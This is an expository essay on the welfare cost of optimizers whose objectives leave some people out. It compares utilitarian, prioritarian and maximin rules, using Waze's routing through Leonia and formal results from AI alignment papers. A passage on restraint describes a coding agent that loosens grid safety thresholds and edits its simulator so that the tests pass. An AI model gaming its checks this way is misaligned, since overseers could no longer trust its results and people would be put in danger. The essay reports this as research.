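# The cost of leaving people out of an objective under utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin welfare

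## People left out of an objective, and three ways to add up welfare

An optimizer searches for the action or setting that most increases a given quantity, called its objective. Route planners, recommendation feeds and AI models trained on human ratings all work this way, at least in part. Most of them affect people whose well-being is not part of the objective, and an optimizer may make those people worse off to benefit the people who are included. How bad the result is depends on how much the excluded people lose and how one weighs their losses against everyone else's gains. Welfare economics has several rules for this weighing, and they give widely different results.

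Leonia, New Jersey, lies just outside one of the bridges into New York City. When the highway was busy, the navigation app Waze sent drivers through the town, and as more people used the app, Leonia's streets filled up at rush hour. The town closed itself to non-local traffic for a while, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, modeled the situation as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, assuming that Waze picks the fastest route for its users. In their model, the app starts sending cars through Leonia once the highway stretch takes longer than four minutes, which corresponds to about 31 miles per hour. The comparison leaves out the noise, exhaust and blocked driveways that residents put up with, so a saving of ten seconds is enough to justify the detour. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design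 courses* (2025) notes that the time saved on such detours is sometimes negligible.

Other towns have had similar problems. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, screened 3,052 news articles and kept 90 that each described a separate incident; 34 reported congestion and nine reported accidents. All 90 were included because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often apps harm residents. Other evidence suggests that apps can also help residents. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from Google Maps, TomTom and others (Waze had no public interface to query). As more drivers followed the apps, traffic moved onto highways and main arteries. In Florence, the share of CO₂ emissions on those roads rose from 18% with no adoption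 to 36% with full adoption. Presumably many side streets got quieter. An optimizer that ignores residents can help them by accident, but nothing in its objective prevents it from harming residents in Leonia.

### Omitted goods and omitted people

AI safety researchers have a standard model of a related problem, in which the objective leaves out a good rather than a person. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes one human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the designers of a content feed care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They include revenue and engagement quality in the objective and leave out the other two, which are at least as hard to measure. The omitted attributes tend to decline, sometimes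 badly. Still, everything the robot does in this model is in pursuit of something the human wants.

When an objective leaves a person out, it leaves out all her attributes, including the ones it counts for other people. A route planner, for example, is built to reduce travel time, but its objective does not include the travel time of people it leaves out. In one incident that Schade and colleagues collected, the omitted person was a New Jersey college student who arrived late to class because app-directed traffic had hemmed in the car outside the house.

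Adding attributes to an objective therefore need not help the people it leaves out. Suppose a route planner scores safety as well as speed, and keeps drivers away from areas with high crime. The drivers are safer, but the areas they avoid lose passing traffic and with it, as Schade and colleagues point out, some of their economic standing. Including safety has created a new problem for the people in those areas, whom the objective still leaves out.

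The deeper difference is between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people. How far one good makes up for another in a person's life is a fact about her, and her choices give evidence of it. In an example from *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy 2024), someone who is indifferent between three euros and two apples values the two apples at three euros. No comparable test exists for two people, because nobody lives both lives and neither person's choices show how much of one's gain would make up for the other's loss. Even when we know how much each person gains or loses, deciding how much one person's gain should count against another's loss is partly a moral choice.

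The economist John Harsanyi made the moral choice more like an ordinary gamble by asking what a person would choose for a society without knowing which of its members she would be. In his framework, social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* explains that this framework ties attitudes to inequality directly to attitudes to risk, and that critics object that with equal weights it cannot separate the two. The objection seems good, because a person might happily gamble with her own income but refuse to gamble with a stranger's.

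### Four ways of being left out

In cost-benefit analysis, people have standing if their costs and benefits are counted. Analysts have argued for decades about who has standing. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, listed foreigners, illegal aliens, fetuses and criminals among the hard cases. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, found that most government agencies still give analysts only permissive or vague guidance on whose costs and benefits count.

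Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, extends the term "standing" to AI. He separates standing (whose values are included) from measurement (how designers find out what those values are) and aggregation (how they combine them). He argues that designers cannot leave the question of standing to the AI system, because any procedure for settling it already includes some set of people. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. A person can be left out at any of the three stages, but can also be included indirectly.

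**Zero weight in the objective.** Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. The occupants may like to go fast, while everyone else would rather the car used less energy. Mersky and Samaras, whom Baum cites, found that energy efficiency per mile varies by 13% depending on how the designers program such a car. The designers may know that other people breathe the air, but the objective has no term for those people, so more data about them would change nothing. Kasy describes how to detect this from outside by working out what weights on different people's welfare would justify the choices someone actually made. He interprets those weights as a measure of effective social power. In the model of Leonia, the residents' weight works out to zero.

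Designers may intend to count everybody and still miss people because their information comes only from users. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) observes that Waze has no explicit channel for feedback from residents who are affected by its routing decisions but don't use the app. Kulynych and colleagues formalize the general problem. Let B be the true social benefit of a system and B̂ the version that the provider writes into the specification. The provider picks the settings θ* that maximize B̂, whereas θ° would maximize B. The harm is the difference B(θ*) − B(θ°), which is zero if B̂ equals B and otherwise usually negative. If B adds up everyone's utility and B̂ adds up only the users', B̂ omits the residents' utility. (Adding up utilities is one of several possible rules, which matters below.) A well-meaning provider could fix this by asking the people it missed.

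People can be included in the data and still be left out of the objective if the method of aggregation ignores how much is at stake for them. Suppose a developer asks 100 people to choose between two behaviours, A and B, and builds whichever gets more votes. Ninety-five slightly prefer A, but A would be ruinous for the other five. The tally is 95 to 5, as it would be if those five only mildly preferred B, and A would still have won if the developer had not asked them. A sum of well-being would have included the full harm to the five, even if the total still favoured A, but a vote count records only which option each person chose. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, write that work on value alignment tends to aggregate across people implicitly or indirectly, so this kind of exclusion can happen without anyone having decided on it.

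**Some people are counted only through other people's concern**, so their weight in the objective depends entirely on how much others care about them. Whittington and MacRae list "representation by others whom they do not choose" as one form of standing. Children are the familiar case. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, but Baum thinks leaving them out may not matter hugely as long as their parents count, because parents invest so heavily in them. He is much less confident about future generations, whom living people tend to discount.

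One person can be left out in several of these ways at once. A ten-year-old in Leonia has no term in the route planner's objective and no phone to send it data. Her father might have spoken up for her, but he may use Waze himself and be glad of the shortcut.

### Well-being, and the rules for adding it up

To measure the loss from leaving people out of an objective, we need a number for each person's well-being, meaning how well her life goes. For n people, these numbers are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. A social welfare function is a rule that turns this list into one number for the whole society.

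Well-being numbers must be comparable between people. A unit of well-being must be the same amount in every life, and a person at 10 must be doing as well as anyone else at 10. If the numbers only rank outcomes for each person separately, it is meaningless to say that one person gains more than another loses. Kasy points out that people's choices do not provide such comparisons. He describes alternatives that people can observe across lives, such as John Rawls's primary goods (rights, income, health and the like) or Amartya Sen's capabilities, the options effectively open to a person. More simply, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021), in *Fair innings?*, give everyone in their model the same utility function. Anyone who rejects interpersonal comparison altogether will also reject the three rules below.

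**The utilitarian sum** is the plain total:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

**The prioritarian sum** applies a function g to each person's well-being before adding:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g is increasing and strictly concave, so it rises by less and less as its input grows. *Double Threshold Prioritarianism* mentions the square root as a candidate. Going from 0 to 1 raises the square root by 1, but going from 9 to 10 raises it by only about 0.16. So if the same gain in well-being could go to either a better-off or a worse-off person, the prioritarian sum is higher when the worse-off person gets it, while the utilitarian sum is the same either way.

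A common family of such functions has a single dial, the priority parameter γ:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log w when γ = 1

At γ = 0 this is the utilitarian sum, and at γ = ½ it ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of the square roots of well-being does. A small gain to someone at well-being w gets the weight w^(−γ), so a gain to a person at 1 counts twice as much as the same gain to a person at 4 when γ = ½, four times as much when γ = 1 and sixteen times as much when γ = 2.

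**Maximin** looks only at the worst-off person:

W = the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

Maximin is the limit of the prioritarian family as γ goes to infinity. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

A prioritarian sum still adds up gains and losses across people, so small gains to enough well-off people can outweigh a serious loss to the worst-off person. Maximin doesn't allow those gains to outweigh that loss, however many people benefit.

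The concavity of g is separate from the diminishing effect of money on well-being. An extra euro does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so a utilitarian who adds up well-being already favours giving euros to the poor. The prioritarian's g applies after this effect, to well-being itself, and expresses a moral view about whose gains matter more. Adler and colleagues use both curves in their model, one for income and one for well-being. An analyst who adds up euros directly uses neither, and so treats an extra euro for a billionaire and one for a starving person as equivalent, an aggregation that Kasy calls "very anti-egalitarian".

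The rules produce totals in different units, so they are awkward to compare. The usual remedy is to convert each total to its equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Suppose two people have well-being of 1 and 9. For the utilitarian sum, the equivalent is their average, 5. For the prioritarian sum of square roots, it is 4, since the average of √1 and √9 is 2, and 2 squared is 4. For maximin, it is 1.

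Prioritarian sums also need a more fully defined scale of well-being than their rivals do. *Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism* (Sakamoto, 2024) gives a short proof of an older theorem by Deschamps and Gevers. The theorem shows that only utilitarianism, leximin and leximin's mirror image (which puts the best off first) meet four conditions. First, adding the same constant to everyone's well-being, or multiplying everyone's by the same positive number, does not change the ranking. Second, an outcome ranks higher if someone gains and nobody loses. Third, swapping people's names makes no difference. Fourth, people whom a choice does not affect have no influence on the ranking. Prioritarian sums fail the first condition because the extra weight they give the worse off depends on where each person is on the scale. To use the formula above,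 a prioritarian must first define what a well-being of zero means.

### Moving well-being from one person to another

The Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, concerns a transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one that keeps the total fixed and leaves the giver no worse off than the receiver. Moving from (2, 8) to (3, 7) is such a transfer. Sakamoto's version requires that the transfer not make things worse, and a stricter version requires that it make things better. The utilitarian sum satisfies the weaker version but not the stricter one, because the total stays at 10. Prioritarian sums satisfy both. With the square root, for example, the total rises from 4.24 to 4.38. Maximin also counts this transfer as an improvement, but it ranks (1, 5, 9) and (1, 6, 8) equally because the worst-off person is unaffected. Leximin ranks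 (1, 6, 8) higher.

An optimizer that takes well-being from excluded people and gives the same amount to equally well-off people whom it counts reverses a Pigou-Dalton transfer. This is a change for the worse under the stricter principle, but it leaves the utilitarian sum unchanged. In real cases, though, the gains and losses are rarely equal. When the counted people gain more than the excluded people lose, the principle no longer determines whether the change is bad, and the answer depends on which welfare rule is used.

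All three rules count everybody, and swapping any two people's positions leaves the total unchanged. When an objective leaves people out, swapping a driver with a resident changes the value being optimized. Utilitarians, prioritarians and defenders of maximin can therefore all object to the exclusion, though they disagree about how much harm it does.

Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 10. An optimizer maximizes the total well-being of 95 of them, and its objective includes every good those 95 care about. It excludes the other five and pushes them down to a floor of 0.1, the lowest level it can drive them to. (The floor is slightly above zero because the logarithm, and every prioritarian function with γ above 1, goes to minus infinity at zero.) Since everyone starts out equal, any priority the five acquire comes from what the optimizer did to them. If each of the 95 rises from 10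 to 10 + x, we can compare the three rules by asking how large x must be for society as a whole to be no worse off than before, and whether any x is large enough.

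## What an optimizer does to people its objective does not mention

The example of the 100 people assumed that the optimizer pushes the five it excludes down to 0.1, but it might have stopped at 9 or left them alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes gives a reason to expect a fall to 0.1. They wrote it about one human who cares about several things, and left combining several people's preferences to future work. Treating each attribute as one person's well-being is therefore an application of their model, not a claim they made. The mathematics allows this, and Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the attributes could be the well-being of different people, as long as we know how to compare them.

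### The model with people in place of attributes

A state of the world is now a list of everyone's well-being, w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. Two things limit which lists are possible. One is a resource constraint, C(w) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that goes up whenever anyone's well-being goes up. Making a person better off always uses something, and making her worse off always frees something. The simplest version is a fixed pool of size R that turns into anybody's well-being at the same rate:

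w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≤ R

The other limit is each person's floor. The lists that respect both limits make up the feasible set.

Society's welfare W depends on everyone, but the optimizer's objective depends only on the people it counts, and it rises whenever one of them gains. The optimizer starts from the current state and moves through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about its route except complete optimization, meaning that the objective eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is none.

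### Why everyone left out ends at the floor

By Theorem 1, if this process settles on some state, everyone the objective omits is at her floor in that state. Suppose the optimizer has settled while an excluded person, Ana, is still above her floor. Lowering her well-being slightly frees some resources, which can make one of the counted people at least slightly better off. The new state is feasible, and the objective is higher in it because it includes the other person's gain but not Ana's loss, so the optimizer had not reached the maximum.

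The optimizer would make the trade however small the gain, even if a counted person gained only one unit for every 1,000 that Ana lost. In the example with 100 people, suppose the pool is 1,000 units, just enough to give everyone 10. Pushing the five down to 0.1 frees 49.5 units, or about 0.52 for each of the other 95. At a worse rate of exchange, the 95 would gain less, but the five would still end up at 0.1.

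Neth points out that the proof needs only the objective, not society's welfare, to rise with each gain, so the result is the same for utilitarians, prioritarians and defenders of maximin. He also stresses that the result concerns only the long run. Without further assumptions about the route the optimizer takes, we can't tell how quickly Ana becomes worse off.

Adding Ana to the objective might not protect her. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They proved that, if the feasible set is bounded, every state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing is the unique optimum of some such objective. These states include ones where one person has nearly everything and another is at her floor.

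When people share a fixed pool, a small error in the weights can leave one of them with the minimum. Suppose two people share 20 units of well-being, each must get at least 0.1, and the objective is 1.01 times the first person's well-being plus the second's. The optimum gives the first person 19.9 and the second 0.1, even though the second has 99% of the first's weight. If the objective used the logarithm of each person's well-being with the same weights, the split would be about 10.05 to 9.95.

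Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Unequal weights are not unusual, however. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that even an ideal competitive market maximizes a welfare function that weights people by what they own at the start, so people who start with little have a low weight.

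### When the loss has no limit

Society's welfare could still rise when the excluded people hit their floors, because the counted people gain. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the losses must outweigh the gains. For every welfare level u, the states with welfare of at least u that the resource constraint allows, ignoring the floors, must form a compact set. In this setting, a compact set contains its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you keep changing the world in one direction, you eventually either run out of resources or push welfare below u.

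If the condition holds, then for any incomplete objective, any excluded person and any welfare level u, however low, complete optimization ends with welfare at or below u as long as that person's floor is low enough. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete objective.

**The plain sum** fails the condition when the resource constraint is linear, as with the fixed pool. If one person gets a million more units and another gets a million fewer, the total is the same and the pool still covers it. The same is true for any other number, so the set is unbounded. Unlimited loss is therefore not guaranteed, but it can still happen, for instance if the pool does twice as much for Ana as for the people the optimizer counts. Each unit she loses then gives them only half a unit, so the total keeps falling as long as she keeps losing.

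The shape of the constraint matters too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a plain sum in their content-feed example, but the resources needed grow with the square of each attribute, and the condition holds. Neth has a similar example with two goods, which we can read as two people. Their well-being levels x and y must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. If both start at 3 and the optimizer counts only the first person, her level rises to about 4.25 and the other person's falls to 0. The total drops from 6 to about 4.25 because each further unit for the first person uses up more of the limit than the one before.

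**The prioritarian sum** can meet the condition even with a fixed pool. Proposition 1 relies on a quantity that the paper calls sensitivity, the change in welfare from a small change in one person's well-being, divided by what that change costs:

sensitivity of person i = (∂W/∂wᵢ) / (∂C/∂wᵢ)

The condition holds if welfare and cost are each a sum of one term per person, if the marginal cost of raising anyone's well-being never drops below some positive amount, and if each person's sensitivity shrinks towards zero, without ever rising, as she becomes better off. With a fixed pool the marginal cost is always 1, so sensitivity is g′(w), the marginal value of well-being. If g′ shrinks towards zero in this way, each further unit taken from Ana does at least as much damage as the last, while further units for the counted people eventually add almost nothing, so the loss exceeds any bound if her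 floor is low enough.

The paper lets attributes fall without limit, whereas the power functions with priority parameter γ need well-being above zero. For γ of 1 or more, g goes to minus infinity as well-being approaches zero, while the pool limits how much everyone else can gain, so the loss can again be arbitrarily large if the floor is close enough to zero. For γ between 0 and 1, as with the square root, marginal value still falls to zero as well-being rises, but the loss is limited because Ana's term can't go below zero.

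**Maximin** welfare is not strictly increasing in each person's well-being, since a gain to anyone but the worst off leaves it unchanged. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't apply. But maximin welfare can't be higher than Ana's well-being, which is at its floor by Theorem 1.

Neth has two objections to the compactness condition. One is that the floor may be too high for the guarantee to matter. If the two people in his example start at 2 each, the optimizer raises the total from 4 to 4.25, even though one of them loses everything. A navigation app can make a resident late or keep her awake, but it usually can't do much worse, so her floor is close to where she began. His other objection is that the condition rules out every welfare function with a lowest possible value, but an optimizer can make society worse off even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

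The second objection seems right. With the logarithm, the prioritarian total can fall without limit, but its equally distributed equivalent never goes below zero. The two measures rank every outcome identically, so whether the loss counts as unlimited depends partly on the units.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, uses only the ranking. It requires that somebody the objective omits is above her floor today, and that every feasible state with her at her floor is worse than today's. In the example of 100 people sharing a pool of 1,000, every prioritarian sum with γ above 0, including the square root, meets this condition because an equal split is the unique best use of the pool. Maximin also meets it. The plain sum does not, because the total can still be 1,000 with the five at their floors.

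### A fixed pool and complete optimization

Starting from an equal split with nothing wasted makes the optimizer look especially bad. If everyone started at 5, with half the pool unused, the optimizer would raise the 95 people in its objective to about 10.5 and cut the five left out to 0.1, and even the logarithmic sum would rise. An optimizer that enlarges the pool, say by inventing something, has the same effect. Growth can make up for the harm in society's total, but it doesn't help the five, because taking from them still leaves more for the others.

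Complete optimization is a stronger assumption than it looks, since most real systems stop well short of the maximum. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied what difference this makes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. One of their examples is a coding agent that manages software for a power grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent acting at random would be unlikely to get its changes accepted.

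According to a theorem called Goldilocks' Law, under mild conditions, some objective combined with some degree of restraint does better than acting with no information, however little information designers can supply about what they want. The theorem shows only that a suitable objective exists, and an objective that omits some people may not be suitable.

With a prioritarian sum, restraint helps for a simpler reason, which is that the early losses do the least damage. Suppose the optimizer stops when the five have fallen from 10 to 9 and shares what it took among the 95. With the logarithm, this first tenth of the fall does less than a five-hundredth of the damage that the whole fall to 0.1 would do. Under maximin, it does about a tenth of the damage. Cross and colleagues suggest building in restraint with quantilizers, systems that choose from a top fraction of actions instead of always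 taking the best one.

### How shared interests protect people

The proof of Theorem 1 also assumes that lowering Ana's well-being always frees something for someone else. That assumption fails when she benefits from things the optimizer provides for the people it counts.

Suppose a city has 10 units to spend, and an optimizer counts one group of residents but not another of the same size. It can buy private goods for either group, which give the recipients one unit of well-being per unit spent, or it can clean the air. Spending z on the air gives each group 4√z units of well-being. The optimizer buys no private goods for the excluded group, but it spends 4 units on the air because, up to that point, each unit spent there helps the counted group more than private goods would. The counted group ends up at 14, with 6 from goods and 8 from air, and the excluded group ends up at 8. Making the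 excluded group worse off would require dirtier air, which would hurt the counted group too.

The protection is incomplete, because an optimizer that maximized the sum of both groups' well-being would have spent all 10 units on the air, giving each group about 12.6. The protection would also disappear if the counted group could get the same air from indoor purifiers for 3 units. The optimizer would then buy the purifiers and leave the city's air dirty, raising the counted group to 15 and lowering the excluded group to 0.

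Working institutions can protect people in the same way, whether or not anyone cares about those people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need their labour, taxes and military service, and that even universal public education is partly a response to this dependence. If AI takes over those roles, it would play the same part as the purifiers, and the link between what institutions do and what people need could weaken or even reverse.

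Law and social norms can create a shared interest where there was none. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a human worker who both earn rewards only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over. The worker walks around it because she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs create these consequences even though her contract doesn't mention vases, and they also protect the vase's owner if he is an excluded person. A robot gets no such guidance unless its designers find a way to supply it.

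### Leaving excluded people unaffected

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to let the optimizer change only what its objective mentions. If every excluded person's well-being stays constant, and the objective values the counted people's well-being just as society does, any gain in the objective is an equal gain in society's welfare. In the example of the 100 people, the five excluded people would stay at 10. Because the pool is already in full use, the other 95 could gain only at each other's expense, so this remedy is most useful when there is waste to remove or the pool can grow.

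Someone would have to know who all the excluded people are and how the optimizer's actions affect each of them. Neth considers the same requirement close to self-defeating for attributes, because designers usually leave out the ones they can't measure. But designers often leave out people whose outcomes they could measure. A resident's delay is no harder to measure than a driver's, and the designers may not have asked her. They can't ask people who don't exist yet, though, and they may not know everyone their system affects.

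Keeping people's well-being exactly constant would also forbid helping them. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, avoid this by lowering an AI agent's reward if others end up worse off than at the start, without raising it if they end up better off. The agent needs a probability distribution over how the others would value each final state, but not their exact identities. A "caring coefficient" sets the size of the penalty, so a large enough gain can still outweigh someone's loss. Another version scores the agent by the expected outcome of whoever would be worst off, as maximin would, which requires telling the affected people apart.

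Both the strict rule and the penalty use the starting point as the standard, so neither requires any improvement for someone who starts out badly off. The strict rule also gives every excluded person a veto, so a route planner that could never delay a resident would have to turn away ambulances. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

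### Revising the objective

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals, a human looks at what the optimizer has done and either gives it a new objective or switches it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can't help in the worst case, where the optimizer does enormous damage for a tiny gain before anyone can react. The best policy in that case is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which takes no more from the people its objective leaves out than it needs for its gains.

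By Theorem 3, the human should then mention the attributes with the highest sensitivities. Close to the current state, any gain in that objective is also a gain in welfare. The human has to revise the list before the optimizer moves too far from that state, so the optimizer must be slow compared with the human checking it.

For people sharing a fixed pool, how this advice applies depends on the welfare rule. Under the plain sum, everyone's sensitivity is 1, so there is no reason to mention one person before another. Under a prioritarian sum, the worst-off people have the highest sensitivities, so the objective should mention them and leave out the well-off. With the logarithm, once the five had fallen to 5, their sensitivity would be about twice that of the others, so the next revision would add them to the list.

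Combining the two remedies does better still. In each round, the human includes only the most and the least sensitive person in the objective and holds everyone else constant. Under the paper's assumptions, repeating this converges on the best feasible state. With a prioritarian sum and a fixed pool, each round is a Pigou-Dalton transfer from the best-off person to the worst-off, and the process ends in equality.

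All of this requires the human to know everyone's sensitivity. Neth describes a less demanding version, in which the human stops the optimizer when welfare starts to fall and then looks for a better objective. The human then needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, though Neth warns that harm may show up late or have other causes. The answer also depends on how people's welfare is combined. If the 95 gain more in total than the five lose, a utilitarian will think things are improving, while a defender of maximin will want to stop.

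The person making the revisions also has to want to protect the excluded people, or at least to hear from them. A driver who checks whether Waze is working well will notice her shorter trip and see nothing to fix. Residents of Leonia could see the problem but couldn't change the app's objective.

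## Utilitarian sums: when the loss stops at the excluded group's share

The five excluded people in the 100-person example together lose 49.5 units of well-being. The utilitarian sum stays the same if the other 95 gain 49.5 units in total, or about 0.52 each, and rises if they gain more. If the 95 gain nothing, because the optimizer wastes whatever it takes, the sum falls by 49.5 from its original 1,000 units, or 4.95%.

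That is almost exactly the five people's share of the population, and the same limit holds much more generally.

### The share bound

Suppose the excluded people are a share s of the population and everyone starts equally well off. Nobody's well-being can fall below zero, and the people the optimizer counts do not lose as a group. At the start, the excluded people have a share s of all the well-being there is. At worst they lose all of it, while the others keep at least what they had, so

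total afterwards ≥ (1 − s) × total before

Leaving out one person in 20 therefore reduces society's well-being by at most 5%, and leaving out half the population reduces it by at most half.

The actual loss depends on how much the others gain from what the excluded people lose. If the others gain r units for every unit lost, and the excluded people fall to zero, society loses s(1 − r) of the total, where s is the excluded group's share. With r = 0, the loss is the full share. With r = 1, as when the five people's well-being passes one for one to the other 95, there is no loss. When r is above 1, the total rises. For example, a detour that saves 100 drivers a minute each and delays 20 residents by three minutes each has an r of about 1.7 if a minute is worth the same to everyone, so a utilitarian would approve of it.

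### When each further unit costs more

Usually r is between 0 and 1, because it gets harder to improve a life that is already going well. This holds in the content-feed example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If the attributes are the welfare levels of four people, with a floor of zero, the highest total is 20, with everyone at 5. An optimizer that counts only two of the four raises those two to about 7.07 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.14. Excluding half the people therefore lowers the total by 29%, rather than 50%.

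For n people of whom k are counted, each counted person ends up at 10/√k, and the total is 10√k. The best total is 10√n. Dividing one by the other gives the fraction that survives:

√(k/n) = √(1 − s)

Excluding one person in four lowers the utilitarian sum by 13%, and excluding three in four lowers it by 50%. Excluding five people in 100 lowers it by 2.5%, which is half of those five people's share.

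When few people are excluded, the others recover about half of what those people lose, because a person at level x uses up x² of the limit. Cutting that person to zero frees an average of x per unit of well-being, since lower units use less of the limit, while raising someone else slightly above x uses about 2x per unit. When many are excluded, the few who remain rise to levels where each further unit uses more of the limit, so they recover a smaller share of the loss. With three people in four excluded, the three lose 15 units in total and the fourth gains only 5.

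More generally, if the sum of xᵖ is fixed, with p at least 1, the fraction that remains is (1 − s)^(1 − 1/p). At p = 1 nothing is lost, and as p grows the loss approaches s, the excluded group's share.

These figures all compare the outcome with the best possible total. A society that starts below that total may gain for a while. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point, whichever two attributes are in the objective.

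### Where the bound fails

The most serious exception is well-being below zero. If zero is a life no better for the person than nothing, torture or untreated pain can push someone far below it. If the five people fall from 10 to −100, they lose 550 units, or 55% of the original total, before any gains to the others. The other 95 would each have to gain about 5.8 to offset this. If well-being has no lower limit, the loss can be arbitrarily large even when the group is small.

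The percentages depend on where zero is. If we add 90 to everyone's number, before and after, the utilitarian ranking doesn't change, but the same loss of 550 units is only 5.5% of a total of 10,000. So "at most the excluded group's share" is useful only if we have a reason for putting zero where we do.

The bound also depends on everyone starting equally well off. If they don't, the limit is the excluded people's share of total well-being, which can be larger or smaller than their share of the population. For example, if 95 people each have a well-being of 10, five excluded people have 17% of the total if they are at 40 each, but only 1% if they are at 2. People whom designers overlook are often badly off already, and the utilitarian bound is especially low for them because they have little left to lose.

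Others may depend on the excluded people. Suppose the five are the only nurses in town, and their collapse takes one unit from each of the other 95. The total loss is then 144.5 units, or about 14%. An optimizer that took full account of the 95 would foresee this and leave the nurses alone. But if its objective covers only the current month, and the 95 fall ill later, it has no reason to spare the nurses.

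A fourth problem arises when we measure what people lose in money or some other resource. Suppose 100 people each earn £30,000, and an optimizer takes £27,000 from each of five and divides the money equally among the other 95, who get about £1,421 each. Total money stays the same, but total well-being falls, because money has diminishing returns. Economists describe how fast they diminish with an elasticity, η, where the value of an extra pound is proportional to income raised to the power −η. At η = 1, an extra pound is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income.

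Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated η from six surveys of happiness covering more than 50 countries and got values between 1.19 and 1.34. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates from 1.0 to 1.5 and adopts 1.0 for British policy. At 1.0, the five people in the example lose about 2.6 times as much well-being as the other 95 gain, and at 1.3 about 3.8 times as much. If η is 1 or more, well-being in the formula falls without limit as income approaches zero, so the share bound can fail outright. This may happen only because the formula was fitted to ordinary incomes and describes destitution poorly.

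### An argument for adding up

All of this takes for granted that society's welfare is a sum. The best-known argument for that is a theorem about gambles from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It is separate from his thought experiment about choosing a society without knowing who one will be. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with three premises:

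- How good a gamble is for each person follows expected utility theory, so it equals the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- How good a gamble is for society follows expected utility theory too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society. This is the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows the outcome).

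The proof needs only two people, Ann and Bob. Give each of them a utility of 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. Let W(a, b) be the value to society when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, and set W(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails leaves both at 0. In the other, heads gives Ann a and leaves Bob at 0, and tails leaves Ann at 0 and gives Bob b. Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. The two gambles are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good for society:

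½W(a, b) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

So W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). When only Ann's outcome varies, society must rank gambles as she does, which makes W(a, 0) a constant times a. The same is true for Bob, so W is a weighted sum of the two utilities. Equal weights require the further premise that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being.

The theorem doesn't settle whom to include. If "everyone" means the 95, the same premises give a sum over the 95.

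Its most contestable step is the comparison of the coin tosses. Suppose a and b are equal. The first toss treats Ann and Bob alike whatever happens, and the second always leaves one of them with the worst outcome. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first, although neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) uses a similar case against egalitarians. Abel and Beth can each have 45 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. The toss is worth 50 to each on average, so both want it, and an egalitarian who forbids it overrules both of them. An egalitarian could answer that one of them is certain to end up at 20 and regret the toss. The five excluded people are in a worse position than Abel and Beth, because nobody offered them a chance of being among the 95.

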